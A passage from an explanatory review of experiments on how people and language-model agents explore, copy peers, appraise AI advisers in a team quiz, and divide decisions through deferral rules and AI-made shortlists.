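| Language models, random start | 93–97 | 62–76% |
| Language models, default start | 84–91 | 25–54% |
| Random choices | 39–47 | about 11% |

The ranges cover landscapes of different difficulty. The extra sentence raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.4 points, while the difference between the best and worst networks was under 3 points for every kind of AI agent. Shorter paths helped the Bayesian-optimisation agents and the language models with a random start, but had no clear effect on agents that all started in the same place.

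The language models also copied their neighbours more often than people did. Agents picked a spot within three cells of one a neighbour had just chosen in 77% of choices with the default start and 86% with the random start, compared with 54% for people in the original experiment. By the last round, the AI agents were on average 2 or 3 cells apart, while people were 10 cells apart.

Copying isn't necessarily a mistake. The Bayesian-optimisation agents did it about three-quarters of the time, and those that copied more tended to earn more, with a correlation of at least 0.87. The correlation was 0.69 for people, 0.42 for language models with a random start and 0.25 for those with the default start. The language models seem to have copied their neighbours without giving enough weight to how well those neighbours were doing.

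He and colleagues could not compare earnings with people's because the original landscapes are not public. Bayesian optimisation is also especially well suited to finding peaks on a smooth map, so its advantage may not carry over to choosing advisers.

### Learning from peers without gaining from it

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) tested whether AI agents do better with peers than alone. Ten agents each played the same 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds. Before pulling an arm, an agent in a social group could look at a peer's last choice and its payoff. Thinking about whom to copy and which arm to pull used a shared budget of 4,096 tokens a round.

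The task did reward learning from others. When simple programs used an upper-confidence-bound rule to decide both whom to learn from and which arm to pull, they earned about 26 points more over the game than similar programs working alone.

Language models gained much less, if anything. Access to peers raised total earnings by 1.5% for Qwen3-14B and 4.0% for Ministral-3-14B, but lowered them by 20.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. All three earned less per token with peers, by 30%, 42% and 52% respectively, although only the drop for GPT-OSS-20B was statistically clear.

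In 93% of the cases where a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied an arm, that arm was better than any it had found by itself. But groups of these agents soon converged on a few good arms and stopped looking for better ones. Some agents also spent so long deliberating about whom to copy that they ran out of tokens. Qwen agents with peers pulled an arm in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for those working alone.

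Jha and colleagues tried reserving half the tokens for the pull and, separately, making agents try a new arm on their own in 15% of turns. Neither change made the social groups outperform solo agents.

In a second set of experiments, agents wrote instructions for themselves and could copy and revise one another's. With peers, GLM-5.3-Flash agents improved sooner, and GPT-OSS-120B agents needed a third fewer tokens for learning. For the same total number of tokens, groups of either model were not clearly better than independent agents. By the end, most agents' instructions descended from one or two of the group's first revisions.

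### Picking a favourite among equals

A group can also converge on one option when its options are equally good. Gao and Bai (2025) studied this in a hiring game in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*. PNAS Nexus has since published the work as *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, with an additional experiment whose participants were hiring professionals. The figures here for the first three experiments come from the 2025 preprint.

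In a hiring game, ten managers each hire one worker a round from any of ten groups and learn whether the hire succeeds. Some managers see only their own results, while others see complete and accurate results for everybody. In one version of the game, one group of workers is more productive than the rest, and in the other, all ten groups are equally productive.

Gao and Bai ran the game with three kinds of manager. Some were programs that used Thompson sampling, so they had no prejudices and followed Bayes' rule exactly. Others were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which received summaries of the results so far. The rest were 2,000 people recruited online, who earned bonuses for successful hires and could tell the groups apart only by the colour of an icon.

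When one group was best, sharing results helped every kind of manager find it sooner, with the programs finding it about 170 rounds earlier. When all the groups were equal, sharing did not produce more successful hires but did concentrate hiring in a few groups.

Gao and Bai measured this concentration by entropy,

−Σ p_k × log₂ p_k,

where p_k is group k's share of all hires. Entropy is highest when all groups have equal shares and zero when one group gets every job. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts it into a more intuitive figure, the number of equally popular groups that would give the same result. The last two columns of the table use this conversion.

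| Managers | Rounds | Gain from sharing when one group was best | Groups in effective use when all were equal: working alone | Sharing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 2.1% | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 4.75% | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| People | 50 | 17.0% | 8.5 | 3.0 |

GPT-4o managers that shared results gave about 80% of jobs to a single group. When people shared results, one group received more than half of the final-round hires in over 78% of games.

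Early luck causes this. Managers who work alone have different lucky and unlucky hires, so they develop different favourites, which roughly cancel out across the market. But managers who share results all see the same lucky and unlucky hires, so they drift towards the same group, and the other groups get few chances to show that they are just as good. The effect shrank when Gao and Bai used more exploratory rules, gave the programs optimistic initial beliefs or increased the number of groups, but never disappeared.

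Sharing results can help people find the best options but also make them favor one of two equally good ones. According to a Russian news report, Коммерсантъ's *Предвзятость при коллективном найме* (2026), 400 people with experience of recruitment or training in a related field chose interns from ten universities, two of which were equally good and better than the others. Those two received 82.4% of the hires when participants shared results, compared with 56% when they worked alone. But when they shared results, one of the two received 69.6% of the hires and the other only 12.8%.

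Gao and Bai found the greatest inequality among the GPT-4o managers, but the comparison with people is unfair because people played a quarter as many rounds and might have narrowed their choices further with more time. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

Language models can also develop favourites without sharing results. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025) argues that models invent new biases when they explore too little. In its hiring game, a single model filled 40 vacancies across 20 kinds of job with candidates from four fictional ethnic groups. Every candidate had a 90% chance of success in any job, but models still came to favour some groups for particular jobs. *AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* (快刀青衣, 2026) gives average scores on an index of job segregation of 1.39 for models and 0.84 for people, with more capable models tending to score higher. Which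 group ended up in which job varied from run to run, so the pattern came from early luck and not from stereotypes in the training data. Reminding the models to be fair did not solve the problem.

Managers in these games lose nothing by favouring one of several equally good candidates, but the candidates they ignore are harmed. Similarly, a team that always asks the same one of several equally good AI agents loses nothing at first. The team starts to lose points if that agent gets worse or if the questions move to a subject another agent knows better, because it has stopped checking the others.

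### Could people and AI correct each other's search?

People alone tend to test options for too long, while language models tend to commit to one too soon, so a mixed team might balance testing and committing better than either. People in the landscape experiment also copied less than AI agents and stayed further apart, which suggests adding people to a group of AI agents would preserve some variety.

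This advantage may disappear when team members can see each other's results. In the hiring game, people who could see everyone's results behaved much more like GPT-4o than like people working alone. A mixed team would probably do better if its people tried the options separately and pooled their results only after each option had been tried a reasonable number of times. This is a guess, because the experiments tested people and AI separately.

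A language model that decides by reading a list of past results may add to a group's tendency to settle early, but a program with an explicit bonus for unfamiliar options can counteract it. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) found that a screening algorithm designed to explore selected better and more diverse candidates for interview than a firm's existing practice. A quiz team could use such a program to remind it of AI agents it has neglected. This would have been useful in the thirty-team experiment, where teams explored their agents too little. Bandit rules can also set how much of a task to leave to people.

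*Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) simulates people and AI searching together for a good solution. It uses an NK model, in which a solution consists of *N* yes-or-no decisions and the payoff of each depends on *K* others. If *K* is zero, improving one decision at a time leads to the best solution. If *K* is high, there are many local peaks, where every small change lowers the payoff although a much better solution exists elsewhere.

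The simulated person considers few decisions and gives more weight to recent ones, while the AI considers more decisions and weights them equally. A third number, *C*, is how many of the first searcher's decisions the second searcher uses as a starting point.

When a person and an AI worked on separate parts of a problem, the AI mostly made the person's search less valuable. The best results overall came when they worked in sequence, with a high-performing person going first and the AI building closely on that person's work. This reverses the common arrangement in which AI generates options and a person chooses among them. When the AI went first, results were best at a moderate *C* and worsened quickly at very high values, because the person relied too heavily on the latest decisions.

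After a low-performing person got stuck on a local peak, an AI that searched at random did better than one that followed consistent rules, because it did not build on the person's poor choices. The random AI became much less useful as the number of decisions it had to search grew.

Sen and Jakkaraju assumed these differences between people and AI rather than measuring them. Their simulated person searches narrowly, whereas the students in Ding and colleagues' experiments kept switching for too long. Their simulated AI searches broadly and consistently, unlike the language models that settled on a peer after a few answers. The case for letting a strong person go first therefore depends on whether real people and AI systems search as the simulation assumes.

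## A combined model tested on thirty teams

Ye and colleagues studied appraisal, risk and exploration in one experiment. Thirty teams of four people each answered 45 four-choice quiz questions, with four AI agents available for a fee. The researchers then tested how well four mathematical models predicted the teams' choices.

### Two minutes a question

The teams followed the sequence described in the opening section. Members had 30 seconds to answer alone, 30 to confer, 15 to decide whether to consult an agent, and 45 to submit a final answer. Each team could consult only one agent per question. After every five questions, members reported one another's influence, as in the 31-team experiment, and rated each agent's accuracy.

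The agents were simulations, not working AI systems. Each gave the right answer with a fixed probability between 60% and 90%. The teams knew only that every agent was right at least half the time.

Teams gained 4 points for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. They lost 1 point for consulting an agent, whether or not the agent was right. All four members had to choose the same answer or the same agent, and a failure to agree counted as a wrong answer.

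### What the payoffs reward

A team that answers by itself, with probability *p* of being right, earns an average of

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1.

If it consults an agent first and is then right with probability *q*, it earns

3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2.

Consulting an agent is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the team's chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. An untried agent could have any accuracy from 50% to 100%, so 75% is a reasonable first estimate. On that estimate, a team that considers only the current question should consult the agent when the team is less than 55% sure of its own answer. Teams could not skip a question, and had no need to, because even a blind guess among four answers earns a quarter of a point on average.

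The probability *q* is the team's, not the agent's, and it can be higher than the agent's accuracy. Suppose a team has ruled out two of the four answers and is evenly split between the others. A 75% accurate agent, whose mistakes fall equally on the three wrong answers, will pick one of the two remaining answers five times in six, and that answer is then 90% likely to be right. If the agent picks an answer the team has ruled out, the team can ignore it and toss a coin. With this strategy, the team is right 83% of the time, compared with 75% if it always copied the agent.

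Loss aversion changes the calculation unevenly. The table shows how sure a team must be before answering alone is the better choice, both for a risk-neutral team and for one that counts each lost point three times.

| Accuracy after consulting, *q* | Risk-neutral | Loss aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 34% |
| 75% | 55% | 54% |
| 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% |

The fee doubles the loss from a wrong answer from 1 point to 2, which makes a loss-averse team less willing to use weak agents. A strong agent makes any loss much less likely, which matters more to such a team than the fee. For an untried agent, the two effects nearly cancel. Under full prospect theory, with the same illustrative values as in the section on risk, the 75% row falls to about 49%, so a team is somewhat slower to try an unknown agent.

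All of this leaves out what a trial teaches. Under Bayes' rule, one right answer raises the estimate for an untried agent from 75% to 78%, and one wrong answer lowers it to 67%. If a team is equally sure of its own answer on every remaining question, and can stop consulting whenever it likes, a trial is worthwhile below these levels of confidence:

| Questions left | Try the agent if less sure than |
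|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 62% |

The limits rise slowly because a team learns little from a single answer about an agent it already knows is right more often than not. A team could gain more if it knew exactly how accurate each agent was. If the four agents were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, a team that always asked the best one would earn 0.75 points more per consultation than a team that picked at random. The team that asked the best agent could also profitably consult whenever it was less than 70% sure.

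### Four models of a team's choice

On each question, the team first chose among eight actions: submitting one of the four answers or consulting one of the four agents. If it consulted an agent, it then chose among the four answers. Ye and colleagues' models estimate how likely each action is to succeed, convert that estimate into a value, and use the values to calculate the probability that the team will choose each action.

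The model they call NB (for naive Bayes) relies on track records. It estimates each person's accuracy by beta updating, as described in the section on appraisal, and assumes that somebody who is wrong is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong answers. It also treats members' mistakes as independent. The probability it assigns to an answer is then proportional to the product, over the four members, of

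- e_i if member *i* chose that answer, and
- (1 − e_i)/3 if they chose a different one,

where e_i is the member's estimated accuracy.

Suppose Ana has an estimated accuracy of 70% and Ben, Cal and Dee 50% each. Ana chooses answer A, Ben and Cal choose B, Dee chooses C, and nobody chooses D. The products are 35% for A, 45% for B, 15% for C and 5% for D, so the two weaker members who agree narrowly outweigh the strongest.

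CENT (for centrality) uses influence instead of accuracy. It calculates each member's eigenvector centrality from the influence reports, then adds up the centralities of the members who chose each answer. If Ana's centrality is 0.34 and everybody else's is 0.22, A gets 34%, B gets 44%, C gets 22% and D gets nothing. CENT and NB can disagree sharply when a team listens to the wrong person, because NB uses members' track records.

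NB again uses beta updating for the agents, starting from a uniform distribution between 50% and 100%. CENT averages the members' ratings of each agent, giving more weight to members with higher centrality. Both models then divide each agent's figure by the total for all four agents, so four untried agents get 25% each.

The next step is to turn these probabilities into values, using 5p − 1 for an answer and 5p − 2 for an agent. A softmax function then gives the chance that the team takes each action. It raises *e* to the power of the action's value and divides by the total for all eight actions:

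probability of an action = e^value / (sum of e^value over all actions).

In the example, NB gives the team a 40% chance of submitting B, a 24% chance of submitting A, and about a 5% chance of consulting any given agent.

The other two models, PT-NB and PT-CENT, take their probabilities from NB and CENT but replace the average payoff with a prospect-theory value. Answering becomes a gamble between gaining 4 and losing 1, and consulting becomes a gamble between gaining 3 and losing 2. Ye and colleagues fitted four parameters to each team: the curvature α, the loss aversion λ, and separate probability-weighting exponents for gains and losses. They used the same curvature for gains and losses, whereas papers usually count five parameters. They tried 11 values of each parameter, or 14,641 combinations, kept the combination that best fitted 30 of the team's questions, and tested it on the other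 15.

### The published result

The researchers could see what a team chose but not how close it came to choosing something else. They therefore scored each model by comparing its prediction with the nearest set of probabilities in which the team's actual choice was the most likely action, or tied for most likely. In symbols, if the model gives action *i* the probability q_i, the loss is the smallest possible value of

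−Σ q_i × log p_i,

where the p_i can be any probabilities that put the team's actual choice at least level with everything else. Lower is better. An appendix also gives results for the ordinary log loss, −log q_i for the action the team actually took, which most researchers would have used.

| Model | Uses | Main loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NB | Track records | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| CENT | Influence | 1.14 | 1.17 |
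| PT-NB | Track records and risk | 0.55 | 1.16 |
| PT-CENT | Influence and risk | 0.57 | 1.11 |
| Random choice | Nothing | 2.08 | 2.08 |

Adding prospect theory cut the loss on the main measure roughly in half, whichever way the model appraised the members, and the difference was statistically clear across the thirty teams. PT-NB and PT-CENT did not clearly differ from each other. Ye and colleagues conclude that team members consider risk and reward as well as one another's reliability, and that a good model of such teams has to include both.

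### How much of the gain comes from attitudes to risk?

The same result is much weaker when measured by log loss. Adding prospect theory lowers the log loss by 9% for the track-record model (NB) and 5% for the influence model (CENT). The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the team's actual choices was 28% for NB, 31% for both CENT and PT-NB, and 33% for PT-CENT, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Both improvements are still statistically significant, but CENT, which has no risk parameters, predicts about as well as PT-NB (p = 0.72).

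The two measures differ because the main one depends on how confident a model's predictions are. When the team chose the action a model rated most probable, the nearest suitable set of probabilities is the prediction itself, and the loss equals the prediction's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. A model can therefore lower its loss by making the same prediction more confidently.

For the example team, NB's loss is 1.71 if the team submits B. With a loss aversion of 3, and no curvature or probability weighting, the value of answering changes from 5p − 1 to 7p − 3, so every gap between the answers' values grows by 40%. The predicted chance of B rises from 40% to 57%, and the loss falls to 1.19. With a loss aversion of 10, the highest value the researchers allowed, the chance of B is 79% and the loss is 0.58, but the order of the four answers is the same in all three cases.

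Confident mistakes add little to the loss on the main measure. If the team submits A instead, the model with a loss aversion of 10 has a loss of 0.77, only 0.19 more than if it had been right. A model that was almost certain of the wrong action would have a loss of 0.69, provided it ranked the right one second. No prediction can have a loss above 2.08, because eight equal probabilities always satisfy the condition and give that figure. Random choice also scores 2.08, so none of the models could have done worse than chance on this measure. The models' advantage over chance on the log loss is real, because that measure has no such ceiling.

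NB and CENT have no parameter that could sharpen their predictions. They apply softmax directly to points, so the predicted probabilities of the two best-supported answers stay fairly close unless the members mostly agree. PT-NB and PT-CENT can stretch the values to suit each team. Testing on separate questions guards against fitting noise, but it does not distinguish a team's attitude to risk from a tendency to stick closely to its best-supported answer. A fair comparison would give NB and CENT one scaling parameter per team. If prospect theory still predicted better, the case for it would be much stronger. The fitted values of α and λ would also help, but Ye and colleagues do not report them.

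The appendix contains another sign that much of the gain comes from sharper predictions. In about half of the test cases, adding prospect theory did not change which actions the model ranked at least as high as the one the team took.

The formula for consulting is also a problem because, as printed, it uses each agent's share of the total appraisal instead of the agent's accuracy. It therefore gives an untried agent a 25% chance of success, which makes consulting it worth −0.75 points. Using the agent's expected accuracy of 75% would make it worth 1.75. Under NB, an agent's share cannot exceed 40%, so consulting is worth at most zero, while the best of four answers is always worth at least 0.25. NB can therefore never predict that consulting is the likeliest action. The same is true under CENT as long as members rate every agent between 50% and 100%. Adding prospect theory rarely helps, because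 consulting has a smaller gain and a larger loss than answering. Consulting can then be the likeliest action only if the agent's share exceeds the probability of the team's best answer, which requires a badly divided team.

Yet the teams consulted an agent on 25.7% of questions. If the researchers' software followed the printed formula, the models were nearly always wrong about the decision that most involves risk and exploration. In the example, using the agents' expected accuracy instead would raise the predicted chance of consulting from 22% to 77%. The software may not have followed the formula, so this does not prove that the published losses are wrong, but it makes them hard to use as evidence about why teams consult.

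The amount of data is also uncertain. Ye and colleagues describe fitting each team on 30 questions and testing on 15, but they write elsewhere that their analysis rests on 270 team answers, which is nine per team.

The experiment modestly supports the idea that attitudes to risk shape these choices. The consistent improvement in log loss could come from risk, scaling or both.

### After the agent has answered

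After a team has consulted, all four answers have the same payoffs, a gain of 3 or a loss of 2. Attitudes to risk can then have almost no effect on which answer the team chooses, and Ye and colleagues compared only NB and CENT.

NB treats the agent as a fifth member. Suppose the example team consults an agent with an estimated accuracy of 75%. If the agent picks A, the probability of A rises from 35% to 83%. If it picks D, which no member chose, B and D tie at 32%.

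CENT mixes the agent's answer with the members' answers, giving the agent a weight *w* and the people 1 − *w*. The researchers estimated a single *w* of 0.9 from 20 teams and tested it on the other 10. With that weight, CENT predicts that the team will adopt the agent's answer even if all four members agreed on a different one, unless they rate the agent's accuracy below about 11%.

Ye and colleagues also tested versions that ignored either the agent or the people.

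| Version | Main loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| NB, people and agent | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| NB, agent only | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| NB, people only | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| CENT, people and agent | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| CENT, agent only | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| CENT, people only | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| Random choice | 1.39 | 1.39 |

This result is better supported than the one about risk. On log loss, the versions that ignore the agent perform at about chance level or only slightly better, so teams plainly used the help they had paid for. It is less clear whether they also gave any weight to their own earlier answers. The full models had lower losses than the agent-only versions, but the difference in log loss could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51 in both cases), and there were only ten test teams.

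A weight of 0.9 may be sensible, even though it sounds like over-reliance. Suppose a team leans towards one answer and considers the other three equally likely. It should then adopt the agent's answer whenever the agent is more likely to be right than the team is. If the team consults only when the agent seems at least 20 points better, it should follow the agent every time. Ye and colleagues similarly argue that teams consult when they are unsure, and so have reason to trust what they hear.

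Copying the agent is a worse choice when the team has real knowledge about some of the options. In the earlier case, where the team had ruled out two options, copying the agent regardless lowers the team's accuracy from 83% to 75%, a loss of about 0.4 points per question. Establishing over-reliance would require counting how often teams gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one, which a model of what teams chose cannot do.

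### Good judges of people, poor judges of agents

In their 2022 review, Askarisichani and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the thirty-team study, go further than the original paper. They write that team members appraised one another accurately but found the agents hard to appraise. Members explored the agents too little, but relied on an agent too much once they had consulted it. They also had trouble reconciling an agent's wrong answer with a teammate's right one, and performance suffered. The review gives no figures for these findings.

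Teams plausibly had difficulty appraising agents because they saw so few answers from each. If 25.7% is typical of a whole session, they consulted agents on about 12 questions, or three per agent if divided evenly. After three answers each, there is about a one-in-three chance that an agent with 60% accuracy will have a record at least as good as one with 90% accuracy, so even a team that made the best possible use of the evidence would often pick the wrong agent.

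Ye and colleagues report that members' ratings of the agents stabilized over the session. This does not show that the ratings were accurate, since teams may have stopped asking some of the agents.

The review attributes the lack of exploration to risk aversion and suggests a link to the pseudo-certainty effect, which it describes as a tendency to avoid risk when the expected outcome is positive and to seek risk when trying to avoid a bad one. The payoffs only partly support this explanation. Loss aversion alone barely changes the point at which an untried agent is worth asking, and even full prospect theory moves it by only about six percentage points. Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, could also discourage exploration.

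The rules of the experiment may have discouraged exploration too. Four people had 15 seconds to agree on one of four agents they knew little about, and then had to agree again on an answer. In the related 31-team experiment by Askarisichani and colleagues, teams reached consensus on an average of 42 of the 45 questions. If each extra agreement also fails about 7% of the time, consulting an untried agent gives a 70% chance of a right answer instead of 75%. The break-even point then drops from 55% to 50%, nearly as far as full prospect theory lowers it, without assuming that any member is loss-averse.

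Judging whether teams explored enough requires knowing how sure they were of their own answers, which agents they asked and when, as well as how often they consulted. If they were less than 55% sure of their own answer on a quarter of the questions, consulting on a quarter would be about right for a team that considered only the current question, and somewhat too little for one that also considered later questions. A team that consults four agents early and then settles on one has explored far better than a team that asks the same agent twelve times.

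The review also reports that groups did better than individuals when they relied on human input or when the agent was right. The finding about when the agent was right is weak evidence for mixed teams, since nobody knows in advance which of an agent's answers will be right. The original paper reports how well its models predicted decisions, but not how many questions the teams answered correctly or how many points they earned. It therefore cannot show human augmentation, human–AI synergy, or a net benefit from consulting.

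### What changes with real AI systems

Simulated agents let the researchers fix each agent's accuracy, which would have been difficult with the AI systems of the time. But such agents are unusually easy to combine with people. If an agent has the same chance of being right on every question, its mistakes don't depend on how hard the question is or what the people got wrong, so it is just as reliable on the questions that stump the team, which are the ones the team will consult it on. Real AI systems and people often make mistakes on the same questions, so an AI that is right 75% of the time overall may be right less often when a team needs it.

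In other ways, the simulated agents gave teams less information. They offered no reasons and did not state their confidence, and no agent was better at some subjects than others, so a team could learn only a single number about each one.

Present AI systems are also much better at questions like these. *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, a VentureBeat article on work by Stanford researchers, reports that leading models score above 87% on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,000 questions in more than a dozen disciplines. Under the experiment's payoffs, an agent with that accuracy is worth consulting whenever the team is less than 67% sure. For an agent with 95% accuracy, the threshold rises to 75%. If all four agents are that accurate, choosing among them hardly matters, and a team loses little by never exploring. The hard part is then recognising the few questions that its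 own members are more likely to answer correctly than the agents are.

Teams may still be unsure which AI to trust when systems differ widely or their accuracy is unknown, as in the quiz tournaments run by Gor and colleagues. These tournaments used questions written to be difficult for both people and AI. Teams' picks of AI teammates roughly matched how well the agents played. An agent's standing in these picks correlated with the points it earned at 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online, but each tournament had only eight agents, so the online correlation could be due to chance.

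Over-reliance was rare on the questions that teams discussed with their agents. Teams that started out right switched to an AI's wrong answer in 1.5% of cases, and teams that started out wrong failed to adopt an available right answer in 3.7% of cases. Their final answers were right 81% of the time, compared with 43% for their own first answers and 59% for an agent picked at random. Over the tournament, teams also got better at telling which agent to believe when the two disagreed on the hardest questions.

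These results do not contradict the thirty-team experiment, because the conditions differed in almost every important respect. The experienced players could read the agents' explanations, and advice was free. Most importantly, agents answered some of the questions in front of everyone, so teams could learn how reliable each agent was without paying or giving up a turn. This suggests that scarce evidence contributed as much to the poor appraisals in the earlier experiment as any special difficulty people have in judging machines, but only an experiment that varied the amount of evidence could confirm this.

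Such an experiment would need only a small change to Ye and colleagues' design. After each question, the screen could show the correct answer and what all four agents would have answered. Teams would still pay for advice they wanted to use, but they would see 45 answers from every agent instead of about three. Over 45 answers, the chance that an agent with 60% accuracy would match the record of one with 90% accuracy is less than one in a thousand.

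## Procedures that divide a choice between people and AI

Seeing more of each agent's answers would help a team decide whose advice to follow. Another approach is to use a procedure that divides the choice between the AI and people in advance, so that nobody has to accept or reject advice case by case.

### Sending each case to a person or to the AI

The simplest such procedure is deferral, in which a rule sends each case either to an AI or to a person. The AI should defer whenever

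(chance that the person is right on this case) ≥ (chance that the AI's best answer is right).

Suppose an AI is 85% sure that an X-ray shows pneumonia, and a rule gives each case to whichever of the AI and the radiologist is more likely to be right. If the radiologist is right about 90% of similar X-rays, the radiologist answers. At 80%, the AI answers. If the probabilities are accurate, the combination is at least as accurate as either alone, and more accurate if each does better on some of the cases.

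Deferral doesn't require the person to see the AI's answer, and a person who hasn't seen it can't over-rely on it or count shared evidence twice. But each decision draws on only one side's knowledge. If the AI has detected a faint shadow and the radiologist knows that the patient has a fever, the decision uses only one of those clues.

The rule has to learn both probabilities from past cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced the first training method that leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The method adds a "defer" output to a classifier with one output for each possible answer. Training raises the output for the correct answer on every case, and also raises the "defer" output on cases that the person got right. The trained classifier then follows its highest output, either giving that answer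 or deferring to the person.

Each training case must come with the correct answer and the answer a person gave, and few datasets include both. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) found only one suitable public set of medical images, with 324 chest X-rays. Up to ten radiologists had read each X-ray, with and without help from an AI. Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so the researchers had to pool them into a single average reader. A rule trained this way cannot learn that one radiologist is better than another at spotting fractures.

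| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI guidance | 92.3% |
| Rule choosing between AI and unaided radiologists | 92.0% |
| Rule that can also choose radiologists with AI guidance | 97.5% |

Ordinary deferral did no better than the AI alone. Accuracy rose only when the rule had a third option, sending the case to the radiologists along with the AI's guidance. That rule sent 38% of cases to people. It did just as well when its only input was which of 14 findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, was being assessed. In effect, it was a list of who should decide on each finding, and a hospital with enough past readings could draw up such a list without machine learning.

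The gain is surprisingly large for such a small dataset, and it needs confirming with other radiologists. The third option also raised accuracy on two larger datasets, from 95.0% to 98.8% and from 95.3% to 96.9%, but Sun and colleagues had to simulate the AI-guided readings for both.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of human answers needed. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, have the system select the cases where it would learn most from a person's answer. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a method that needs no deferral training.

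### When the person or the cases change

A rule based on past cases can go wrong if people's accuracy changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much such changes reduced accuracy. An AI classified sequences of 50 pictures and could defer any of them to a simulated expert, whose accuracy rose and fell like that of a real annotator. For three annotators, the system was right 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of the time with a fixed deferral rule, and 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% with a rule that allowed for the changes. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, although the smallest gain in that test could have been due to chance.

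Most of the improvement came from knowing how an annotator's accuracy usually changed over a session. Removing the expert's recent results from the rule's inputs reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 percentage points. Those results mattered more when the expert's accuracy departed from the usual pattern.

The deferral rule gets data on an expert's performance only from the cases it defers to them. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no data on whether they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring cases just to check the expert's current performance. In a hospital, that means sending some real patients' scans to the reader who currently seems less reliable.

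The AI's side of the comparison can also fail. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that the confidence a model learns in training may translate poorly to different kinds of cases. An AI trained on one hospital's scans could be confidently wrong about another's, and would then keep cases it should pass to a person.

### Giving the person a shortlist

An AI can rule out some options and leave the final choice to a person, instead of handing over whole cases. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) work out when this helps, using a standard model of how people and algorithms misrank options.

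Suppose there are three options, and a person and an AI each rank the best one first 66.5% of the time, with independent errors. The AI removes the option it ranks last, and the person picks from the other two. In 6.0% of cases, the AI removes the best option, which the person would have chosen. In 8.8%, it removes an inferior option that the person would have chosen, and the person then picks the best one. Together they are right 69.3% of the time, so they achieve synergy even though they are equally accurate alone.

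This depends on the person forming their own judgment. If they treat the AI's ranking as the truth and make their usual errors in following it, the pair is right only 55% of the time, much less often than the AI alone. Showing the shortlist in random order is therefore safer.

A shortlist also adds little when the AI is strong. In the same example, the person would benefit from a shortlist by an AI that is right only 60% of the time, but an AI that is right 71% of the time does better alone. The stronger AI loses too much by offering two options even when it is nearly certain of the answer. A variable-length shortlist avoids this problem because the AI can offer one option when it is sure and several when it is not.

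### Narrowing the choices in a wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, use variable shortlists for decisions in which each action affects what happens next. At every step,

1. a trained AI scores each available action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0,
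2. the system adds a small random boost to every score except the best,
3. it keeps the best action and any other whose boosted score is within ε of the best, and
4. the person chooses one of the actions that remain.

Suppose four actions score 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0. If ε is 0.1, the person chooses between the first two. If the second action scored 0.7 instead, the AI would select the first and the person would have no choice. The person can always take any action when ε is 1, and the AI nearly always decides when ε is 0.

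The best value of ε depends on how people choose, so the system has to find it by trial. The random boost makes average performance change smoothly with ε, so a result at 0.10 also gives information about 0.11. A bandit method uses this smoothness to narrow the search. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tries the midpoint of each half in a few games. It then drops any interval that did clearly worse than the best one, halves the rest, and repeats with more games for each interval.

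The researchers tested the system with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game on a grid of 100 tiles. Players tried to save as many tiles as possible. At each step, the player put out the fire on one tile. Fire could then spread from other burning tiles to healthy neighbours, more easily where the trees were dense. A tile burned for three steps unless the player put it out. The AI was trained beforehand on 150,000 simulated games.

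Across the 16,000 plays, ε ranged from 0 to 1, mostly between 0 and 0.3. The AI alone did much better than people alone. People with shortlists did best when ε was between about 0.08 and 0.12, where they did 29.65% better than people alone and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The score counts tiles lost to fire, so if the AI lost an average of 40 tiles per game, people with shortlists would lose about 39 and people alone about 56.

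This result narrowly qualifies as synergy. The difference from the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and several other values of ε also beat the AI. However, the researchers chose the best range after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. They also did not test people who saw the AI's recommendation and were free to ignore it, so the experiment cannot show that restricting people's choices works better than advising them.

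The AI took the state of the game as its input, so people probably contributed a different ability rather than extra information. People who have information the AI lacks, such as which road a fire engine can reach, might add more.

### What people lose when an AI removes options

A shortlist sometimes leads people to a wrong answer when they would have been right without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. They studied it using the distorted images from Steyvers and colleagues' work on human and machine errors. Every setting that removed any options caused some counterfactual harm.

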